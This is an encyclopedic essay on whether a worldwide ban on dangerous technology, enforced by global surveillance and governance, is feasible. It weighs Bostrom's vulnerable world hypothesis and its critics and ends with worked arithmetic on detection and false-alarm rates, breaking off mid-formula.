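# Global surveillance and a worldwide ban on dangerous technology: feasibility, stability and enforcement

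## What is a worldwide regime restricting technology?

A worldwide restriction regime is the system of laws, institutions, monitoring and force that keeps a technology banned or tightly limited everywhere on Earth. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are partial versions, which forbid their members to make biological and chemical weapons. A full regime would also bind states that never agreed to it, cover private laboratories and individuals, and have to last for decades or permanently. Philosophers and strategists who study the long-term future take the idea seriously because some future invention might be too dangerous for anyone to have.

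A ban needs verification, which gives each party justified confidence that the others are complying, "typically by detecting violations" (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). Detection is much easier where the technology has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine, supplier or skill without which nobody can make it. For nuclear weapons, the chokepoint is the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb requires, both of which are very hard to produce. Inspectors most fear breakout, when a party abandons the ban, openly or in secret, and races for the forbidden capability. Breakout time is how long that race takes, and therefore the most time everyone else has to notice and respond.

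### Who could hold a ban in place

A worldwide regime restricting technology could be a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines as all humankind "united under one common political authority". Albert Einstein called for one in 1946, with a constitution that would give it sole control of offensive weapons. The international lawyer Richard Falk later listed the minimum requirements for a world government: compulsory settlement of disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. The United Nations falls far short of these requirements because its members keep their armies.

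A single dominant state could impose such a regime without other states' consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that one superpower might become strong enough to impose a protective scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. He says this would suffice but does not recommend it.

The remaining candidate is a coalition of states that bind themselves by treaty and then pressure outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would use export controls and sanctions against states that stay out.

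A treaty, a dominant state and a world government differ in practice in who can abandon the restrictions. A treaty member can withdraw, or cheat and dare the others to act. Under a dominant state, only that state can do so, and nobody could under a world government that really held all the serious weapons.

At their strongest, all of these arrangements are what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is broader than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code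 could qualify, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that holdouts found it in their interest to join. A singleton could contain as much internal variety as a liberal democracy does. Every version can solve global coordination problems, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off.

Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), name three arrangements that would meet the definition of a singleton: a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon, and "a highly robust system of inter-state cooperation". They take no stand on which is best. The cooperation must be highly robust because the first of a singleton's powers is to prevent its own collapse, which an ordinary treaty with a withdrawal clause cannot do. Most arms control is therefore restriction without a singleton, and whether that can ever be enough is an open question.

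A singleton's power to suppress every threat to itself also makes it frightening. Bostrom thinks a singleton might prove "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop all internal challenges. That would be lock-in, where some important feature of society becomes very likely to persist for a very long time. The worst case is stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control that keeps power for centuries or longer. When a state goes bad today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours may inspire reform, but none of these checks would apply to a bad singleton.

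### Giving up everything, or only some things

Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology. The modern dispute about it began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). The essay called for relinquishment in three fields: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. Joy argued that while the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century required rare materials, secret information or large-scale work, the new technologies would require only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He judged that developing defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat, and concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, which included "limiting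 our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy drew hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, but he acknowledged that repeating it would require inspectors to verify compliance on an unprecedented scale, in commercial laboratories and in cyberspace, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also argued that the harder it is to tell a forbidden activity from legitimate ones, the harder a ban is to verify. Nuclear work in 1945 separated fairly well into military and commercial uses, and bomb tests could be detected by their radioactivity. Genetic work is harder to separate by use and has no comparable telltale sign.

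The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, accepted the dangers but thought Joy's remedy too broad. He considered giving up all technology neither desirable nor feasible, and giving up whole fields untenable too. Nanotechnology, for example, results from a general trend towards smaller devices and is being developed in countless separate projects. He argued that a ban on the field would drive the work underground and leave deadly expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists build nothing that can replicate itself in a natural environment.

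Joy and Kurzweil disagree less than their reputations suggest, because Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The philosopher Max More (2000), in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, rejected Joy's plan. He argued that six billion people, many of them in desperate need of what these technologies offer, would not go along with it voluntarily, and that coercive enforcement would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

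Relinquishment is general if it covers all new technology and selective if it covers only named kinds. Joy's proposal was selective, though very broad. Bostrom dismisses general relinquishment because it would require nearly all invention to stop everywhere, and because success would itself be a catastrophe. The result would be permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches a much higher level of technology. He does not object to selective restraint, and gives the example of discouraging research on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium easier to enrich for bombs.

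Selective bans have the added difficulty that someone must know what to forbid. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that governments can find and avoid the dangerous branches. He grants that critics may think the space too complex to map, but replies that the burden of proof is on them. This seems to dismiss the objection too quickly. Without such a map, a selective ban can cover only dangers that someone has already foreseen.

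### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's best-known argument starts from this ignorance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or a shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the "devastation of civilization" extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

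Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. That death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, as a share of the people then alive. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and an event well short of extinction can be that bad.

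The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, and he describes it by three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before it happens, as opposed to punishing it afterwards. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
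- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The anarchy is only partial because states restrain people and treaties restrain states. But murder still happens in well-run countries, and wars still happen despite treaties.

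To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Suppose it had turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he and Einstein then convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government sites. Universities close their physics departments, but the expelled students speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad discover the method independently. In the optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and perhaps execute people on the spot for possession.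 In the other version, societies break into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

Nuclear bombs need scarce fissile material, but nobody knew this before doing the physics. Bostrom makes this point with his "easy nukes" scenario, in which bombs can be made from common materials.

### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the model case of a **Type-1** vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people no punishment would deter, makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less harm each use has to do to create this vulnerability. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Civilization probably would not survive if the same team could spend that year producing a pathogen that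 could kill billions from a single release. Even a very small residual is enough, and Bostrom finds it plausible that it includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. One example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines helped to keep the peace because neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's before they fired back. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unscathed. Each side would have known that the other knew this, so a war could have started even if neither wanted one.

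**Type-2b** involves a great many weak actors, each with a reason to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius, rather than the nearly three degrees of actual forecasts. Each driver or power station would contribute only negligibly to the warming. He suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population to do such slight damage.

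A **Type-0** vulnerability is a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident as soon as somebody discovers the technology. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if it results from bad luck, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated.

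### Policing people and governing states

These types call for different kinds of power, because stopping individuals requires policing inside states and stopping states requires power over the states themselves. Almost all of a restriction regime's burdens and dangers follow from this difference.

Some of the people who would cause a Type-1 catastrophe cannot be deterred, so the police have to catch them while they are still preparing, which means watching everyone closely enough to see the preparations. Bostrom's extreme example is a population that wears cameras and microphones around the neck. This surveillance would not protect a country from another state's first strike. It may even make a government more dangerous to its neighbours, since the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade. Preventing a first strike requires an authority that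 can forbid states to use the weapon and enforce the ban. "Worse global warming" also calls mainly for power over states, because emissions build up slowly and each government can penalize its own polluters after the fact.

Bostrom calls this power over states "global governance", by which he means a capacity that still works when a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign one. Many political scientists use the term for something weaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it to describe a looser kind of collective regulation "without coercion".

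Some dangers require the power both to monitor individuals and to compel states. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would expose the whole world. Other states would then need a way to compel it. Even both powers together would not prevent a Type-0 accident, in which scientists mistakenly judge a catastrophic experiment to be safe. A world government with flawless police would license the experiment unless its scientists were better at spotting the error.

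Bostrom treats restricting technology as a separate response from policing and global governance, and he argues that it and the other alternatives offer only limited protection. He thinks that with both effective policing and global governance, research could safely continue despite most vulnerabilities. But a lasting ban would also need both, policing to stop private researchers and global governance to stop government laboratories. How much of each it needs depends on who can make the banned technology. If only large states can, the regime may leave private life mostly alone. If a graduate student can, it needs watchful police in every country and a way to coerce any country that won't provide them. Technologies also tend to get cheaper, so a ban that at first only has to restrain large states may later have to restrain individuals too.

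Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable on balance. He says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis gives a reason to favour such measures, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he does not estimate that probability. Against this he weighs the risks of despotism and of a world order with a single point of failure. He suggests reducing the danger through structured transparency, which means designing an information system so that each party learns only what it is entitled to know and several parties must consent before more is released. He does not claim that anyone could make this work in practice. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, still found the analysis one-sided. He pointed out that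 scholars of government have long documented the problems with having more of it as well as the advantages, and argued that anyone who looks to the far future for new benefits of strong governance should also look there for new harms.

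## Is such a regime the only protection against very dangerous inventions?

Bostrom's case for stronger policing and global governance is an argument by elimination. He lists the ways in which a vulnerable world could save itself and discards those that look too weak:

1. If technological development continues, humanity may at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely under the semi-anarchic default condition.
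2. Only four things could prevent it: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.
3. Restricting technology offers only limited protection.
4. Changing motives offers only limited protection.
5. Policing alone cannot stop states, and global governance alone cannot stop individuals.
6. Therefore a general ability to survive dangerous inventions requires both policing and global governance, in far stronger forms than exist today.

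The second premise, that there are only four ways to stay safe, follows from the definition of the hypothesis. Bostrom predicts devastation if technology keeps developing and three features of the present order persist: weak policing, weak global governance and widely varying motives. Each of the four remedies removes one of these conditions. Vaccines and bomb shelters are not on the list because, if such a defence worked well enough and came early enough, the invention would not make devastation extremely likely. People who rely on defences are therefore disputing the first premise.

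### Why restriction and persuasion look weak

Bostrom sees no hope of halting all invention, but he supports differential technological development, a milder policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Researchers would avoid working on biological weapons and on any climate engineering that one person could carry out, and they would hesitate to develop machines that synthesize DNA. Funders would support disease monitoring and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. This could help even if people eventually invent everything they can, because a defence is far more valuable if it arrives before the weapon. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that if their work didn't change when the discovery was made, it would waste resources and they should stop anyway.

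The policy has two limits. First, it works only if people have some clue about what a line of research will produce. They have none in Bostrom's original picture of the urn, so he has to amend it by giving the balls textures that hint at their colours. Second, the policy only delays dangerous inventions. If attack still has the advantage over defence at the highest level of technology, the danger will remain when the delay ends.

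Changing motives looks even less promising against Type-1 vulnerabilities, where a few malicious individuals can do the damage. If one attacker is enough, shrinking the apocalyptic residual (the people willing to cause such destruction) prevents the disaster only if nobody is left in it. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Each attacker might be able to kill a million people, ten million or a billion, and he treats these orders of magnitude as roughly equally likely.

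A worked example shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The risk then grows with the logarithm of the number of attackers available. Halving the residual from 8,000 people, or one in a million, to 4,000 reduces the number of tenfold bands covered from log₁₀ 8,000 ≈ 3.9 to about 3.6, so the risk falls by only about 8 per cent. This result depends on the assumed even spread, and halving the number of attackers would help much more if most dangerous technologies required several thousand of them.

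Motives matter more where only a few states hold the weapon. A "safe first strike" would be far less alarming between countries that regarded each other the way Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom is pessimistic again for Type-2b vulnerabilities, where very many people each do slight damage for a small gain. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a gain of 2 per cent of income instead of 1 per cent, this would prevent disaster only if the actual gain fell between those two figures.

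He dismisses several narrower measures in the same way. Secrecy fails when somebody rediscovers the secret. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't care about it. A careful laboratory achieves little if careless ones come after it.

All of this is fair, but the test is severe. Bostrom rejects each measure because some conceivable invention would defeat it, and policing and global governance would each fail that test too. Even together, he thinks, they would deal only with "most" vulnerabilities. A government that wanted protection against the most likely dangers could reasonably settle for a combination of partial measures. Bostrom himself suggests starting this way, with better tracking of biological materials and equipment, background checks on some laboratory staff, and stricter rules about who may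 buy from biotechnology suppliers. He warns that these would cover only some scenarios, perhaps temporarily. His conclusion is less sweeping than it sounds, because it is about a *general* ability to survive.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to act if they waited for a specific danger to appear before building anything drastic. The superpowers lived with an obvious nuclear danger for decades and agreed on only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger might work out how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a means of mass destruction within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he concedes that even this might make oppression more likely.

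### Watching people so that research can continue

Most people who want a restriction regime want surveillance to enforce a ban. Joy's laboratory inspectors would have served this purpose, as would the monitoring in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. Bostrom instead offers surveillance as a way to let research continue safely.

Banning dangerous research affects whom the police have to watch. Under a ban they look for research, which may require rare equipment, trained staff and years of work. If they miss a laboratory this year, they may still find it before it succeeds. If the research goes ahead and its results become public, the police have to look for misuse instead. They then have to watch everyone for as long as anyone knows the method, and a single lapse could be fatal.

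On the other hand, a ban covers only dangers that somebody has foreseen, and it gives up whatever good the research would have done. Bostrom's arrangement keeps those benefits and might also protect against unforeseen dangers, if the police could recognize a novel attack while someone was preparing it. He grants that this depends on how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent activity.

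The two aims are compatible, because a world with enough power to make research safe could also enforce selective bans. The third premise therefore shows only that a ban cannot replace policing and global governance.

### The case for tyranny

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives a blunter version of the argument in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), where he writes that he had not previously thought any argument against libertarianism very strong. He observes that technologies are becoming more powerful, cheaper and easier to use, and that people can use nearly all of them to do harm. An airliner holds enough energy to carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean, and the hijackers of September 2001 used that energy to kill. Huemer argues that if these trends continue for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. He expects that somebody among eight billion people will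 want to, and predicts that humanity would not survive the following day.

Huemer then goes through the options. Tight control of dangerous technologies has worked so far because there are only a few, but there will be more, and nobody can foresee every way of using them. Defence usually costs more than attack. When the Soviet Union considered building a missile defence during the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles, since a missile was cheaper than the means of stopping it. That leaves close monitoring of everyone at all times, especially government officials. Huemer admits he chose the word "tyranny" to attract readers, and he does not defend prison camps or censorship of the government's critics. He lists a fourth option, "A better alternative", but leaves it blank and asks readers to fill it in.

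One person suggested to Huemer that humanity might have spread to other planets by the time world-destroying weapons exist. He answered that such weapons look much closer than permanent settlements elsewhere. Another suggested better upbringing. Huemer replied that culture already teaches people not to murder, which makes murder rare, but not rare enough if each of eight billion people could kill everyone. A third pointed out that states have been the most effective means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this leaves open what to do about crazy individuals.

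The argument depends heavily on extrapolation. Technology could become more powerful and cheaper without ever letting one person destroy everything, if defences improved as well, and the general rule about attack and defence rests on only one example, missile defence. Huemer also leaves out half of Bostrom's problem, because he does not explain how a government that watched all its citizens and its own officials would get other governments to do the same.

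### Is destruction getting easier?

The trend that Huemer relies on is hard to find in the past. Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are gaining the power to do more damage with guns, germs, aircraft or computers, and says nobody has shown him a data series with such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could two thousand years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who in 2018 plotted an index of weapons' theoretical killing power. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons had about the same killing power per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

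This weakens Huemer's argument more than Bostrom's. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a trend, because a single discovery could break any pattern. If nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make, the record would have looked reassuring until the day of the discovery.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a historical example of how misleading experience can be. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with carbon dioxide for air, which normally puts fires out, and magnesium sand with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire and would have no reason to worry about one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once they learn enough chemistry,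 one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly.

Nielsen argues that we cannot rule out such a reaction just because it has not already occurred naturally and wiped us out. Nielsen's reason is that random processes try only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones.

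He calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but concedes that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it is a claim about all the technologies that people might ever invent and how they combine. For example, fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade.

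This is awkward for Bostrom, because on his own account the case for stronger policing is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Hanson also cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". For any extreme but unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent, someone can describe another that it would cause. Ignoring both would be a mistake, but the argument by elimination doesn't show which is more likely.

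There is also some doubt about how many of the people who want to destroy civilization, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would be able to carry out an attack. Terrible weapons have existed for decades, and nobody has yet used one to devastate civilization. Perhaps doing so is harder than it looks, or most of the people who want to are incompetent, or ordinary police work is better than its critics think. Bostrom can reply that some groups do have the motive. Both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

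### Better defences

Believers in rapid progress can use Bostrom's urn to argue against him. Suppose that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn. Then people should draw many balls at once, and quickly. Drawing more at once makes it more likely that the antidote comes out before the danger or alongside it, and drawing faster shortens the time they spend without it. On this view, a worldwide ban would be a mistake even if the hypothesis were true of a slower civilization, because it would hold back the antidotes along with the black balls.

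But a vaccine protects only the people who receive it, and defenders may have to equip billions of people, while an attacker has to succeed only once, in one place. If infecting each victim costs a few dollars, masks and vaccines may have to cost even less. The claim that every danger has an antidote is also as hard to test as Bostrom's hypothesis. He thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, for example, in which case a world where anyone could make them would remain permanently vulnerable.

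Differential technological development is more cautious, since it speeds up only protective technologies, but these are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones. Cheaper ways of making vaccines may also make it easier to produce pathogens, and a clumsy rule against the pathogens could delay the vaccines. The most law-abiding researchers will also be the first to obey such rules. If an international body forbade laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted fuel for power stations would comply, but a government that wanted bombs might carry on.

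Someone also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it. In his view, neither Bostrom's proposal nor Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc" manifesto explains how to make markets favour protective technologies, though Buterin wants them to. Nielsen's suggestions include new financial instruments and a tax on technologies that harm bystanders, roughly like a carbon tax. Such a tax is easier to set for harm a technology is doing now than for a catastrophe it might cause later.

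Better air filters and disease monitoring would be worth having in either kind of world, and they do not require a police state. They reduce the number of inventions that could devastate civilization, though not necessarily to zero.

### A map of the dangers

Ćirković disputes the third premise. He thinks Bostrom treats invention as a lottery and so leaves society to react after a dangerous technology has appeared, when it could direct research from the start. His example is a broken car. An owner who knows nothing about cars might despair of finding the fault among tens of thousands of parts and conclude that he must either buy a new car or constantly monitor every component. A mechanic finds the fault easily because he has a rough map of how the parts work together. Ćirković believes such a map of technology must always be possible, since engineers build each new device in steps from neighbouring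 ones. Researchers could assemble it from patent analysis, expert surveys, simulations and "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics permits before anyone can build it.

A good enough map of the tree of technologies would let selective bans cover far more dangers. Ćirković answers those who call such a map too complex to make by recalling that the philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, and that Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. He admits that these examples do not prove the map is possible. The comparison with a mechanic gives little support either, because mechanics learn from thousands of earlier breakdowns, while nobody has seen a finished tree of technologies or a civilization that a black ball destroyed.

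A good map would also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase a risk by spreading harmful information, and a map of every black ball would show attackers where to look. Nielsen gives a real example of how little information they might need. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but declined to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design, though the bomb still required plutonium.

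Ćirković's proposal could make a restriction regime much narrower and less oppressive, but it would not remove the need for one, because somebody would have to keep the map secret and keep researchers away from the places marked on it. He also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, because he thinks repression creates attackers. That reasoning would count against heavy surveillance too.

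### Collapse without a black ball

Bostrom looks for a single fatal invention, whereas Manheim (2020) argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that the accumulation of useful, individually harmless inventions could cause a civilization to collapse. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if one of these failed. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories, remote servers and supply-chain software, and a failure in any of them can disrupt many farms at once.

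In Manheim's simple model, a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, so the whole fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, this is about 63 per cent. He suggests that if technology develops indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

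Manheim says that the hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. The first is that new technology will go on favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport. The second is that economic growth will not produce such abundance that spare capacity becomes cheap. The third is that weaknesses will stay hard to spot in advance. The first assumption is open to doubt because computer networks, for instance, are both efficient and robust. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to survive the failures they expected, which leaves the networks exposed to unexpected ones.

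If he is right, surveillance would not address the danger, because nobody in his scenario is doing anything wrong. Bostrom could answer that global governance would still help, because a company that keeps spare capacity bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, and a strong authority could require all companies to keep some. But this would require safety standards and stockpiles rather than surveillance, and a worldwide monitoring network would be one more complicated system that could fail.

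### Who speaks for humanity?

Some critics in international security studies worry less about the argument's logic than about how governments would use it. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposes a framework for security policy aimed at protecting humankind. He warns that treating threats to humankind as matters of national security could make them worse. That seems plausible, since a state concerned only with its own safety has a strong reason to respond to a terrible weapon by building another.

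Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply also titled *Existential security*, welcome the attempt but distrust the result. Once officials describe something as a threat to survival, they can justify measures that nobody would otherwise accept. Hobson and Corry define a threat as direct and looming, like an army at the border, and a risk as a condition that makes some future harm possible. They accuse Bostrom of treating mere risks as threats, which could justify emergency measures almost anywhere and indefinitely. They also ask who would define humanity's interests, and fear that a dominant state or a "global security elite" would pass off its own interests as everyone's.

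This is partly unfair to Bostrom, who offers a reason for stronger powers and leaves the final judgment open. Ćirković defends him against Hobson and Corry by arguing that his measures become harsher only as the danger grows. But nobody can measure the danger from inventions that do not exist yet, so nobody can check that the response is proportionate. Nor would any event show that the emergency was over. Hobson and Corry do not offer another way to stop a determined attacker, but they do show that the regime's powers might never lapse.

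### Where the argument holds

Such a regime is the only protection against an invention that meets several conditions at once. An individual or small group can use it. The ingredients are too common to control, and the recipe is public or easy to rediscover. A few uses, or the many separate uses to be expected, would devastate civilization, and no defence can reach people in time. "Easy nukes" would meet all of these conditions. An engineered pathogen might, depending on how much skill and equipment it took to make and how quickly vaccines and other protection could reach everyone. The only remaining option against such an invention is to stop each attacker beforehand, in every country, which requires both the regime's policing and its power over governments.

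Most other dangers allow more alternatives to such a regime. Governments can guard scarce materials if a weapon depends on them, and no worldwide regime is necessary if a cheap defence arrives early. Preventing first strikes and slow pollution calls for power over states rather than cameras around people's necks. Policing or a ban can prevent an accidental catastrophe only if somebody suspects the danger first.

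Even where the argument is strongest, showing that every other remedy fails does not show that policing would succeed. If police could not reliably catch such attackers in time, the only protection left would be to prevent the discovery itself, the option Bostrom set aside as too weak.

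## What would it take to watch everyone closely enough?

The case for preventive policing depends on how many attackers would get past the police. Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million would mean 8,200 such people in a world of 8.2 billion. Nobody has counted them, and the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. The calculations below are therefore illustrations, but they show how well a worldwide police system would have to perform.

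### How many attackers could slip through

Suppose that each of the 8,200 makes one attempt, and that a single success would devastate civilization. To keep the expected number of successes below one, the police would have to stop more than 1 − 1/8,200 of the attempts, or about 99.988 per cent. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent if the attempts were independent.

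| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 | almost certain |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 99.97% |
| 99.988% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Police could stop a smaller share of attacks and still prevent devastation if each attack did less damage. In the "easy nukes" scenario, where anyone can build an atomic bomb from common materials, Bostrom suggests that devastation might require an attacker in each of several hundred cities. If it took 300, police would have to stop a little over 96.3 per cent of attempts to keep the expected number of successful attacks below that. More than 200 cities might still be lost.

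The police get more than one chance to notice a plot if the preparations take time. Suppose they have an even chance of noticing it on any given day, independently of other days. A plotter who needs 14 days then escapes with probability 1/2¹⁴, or one in 16,384, so even this mediocre detector would beat the 99.988 per cent target. But the days are unlikely to be independent, because if the police can't see what a plotter is doing on Monday, they probably can't see it on Tuesday either. If one plotter in a thousand finds a lasting blind spot, about eight of the 8,200 get through however long they take. And if someone can assemble the weapon in an afternoon, the police get only one chance to notice.

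### False alarms

Judging a surveillance system requires knowing how many innocent people it flags as well as what share of plotters it catches, because arresting everybody would catch every plotter. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and a test flags every plotter but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Screening the whole world once would produce about 8.2 million false alarms, and only about one flagged person in a thousand would be guilty. When plotters are rare and the test catches nearly all of them, the guilty share of those flagged is roughly the share of plotters in the population divided by the false-alarm rate.

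Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that means 820,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000. This limit is ten times stricter than the test above, and it covers everyone wrongly jailed over the whole period. If the system judged everyone afresh each day for a year, and its errors were independent, it could wrongly condemn only about one person in 3.65 million per day and stay within the limit.

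He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to "some set of unreliable indicators", has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. To raise the probability from one in a million to 1 per cent, the indicators would have to be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else, which is true of few warning signs for any crime.

A milder response to suspicion would make false alarms easier to tolerate. Bostrom suggests making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear surveillance devices, as an alternative to prison. A list of one person in a thousand would have 8.2 million names, and watching them would cost a thousandth as much as watching everyone. But the list would work only if it included practically all the plotters, and the authorities could not draw it up without already knowing a good deal about everybody.

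### Survival over time

A single round of screening understates the problem, because new plotters grow up every year. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a formula for how long a civilization lasts under a steady threat. It uses two quantities: E, the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilization is still standing after y years is

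C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

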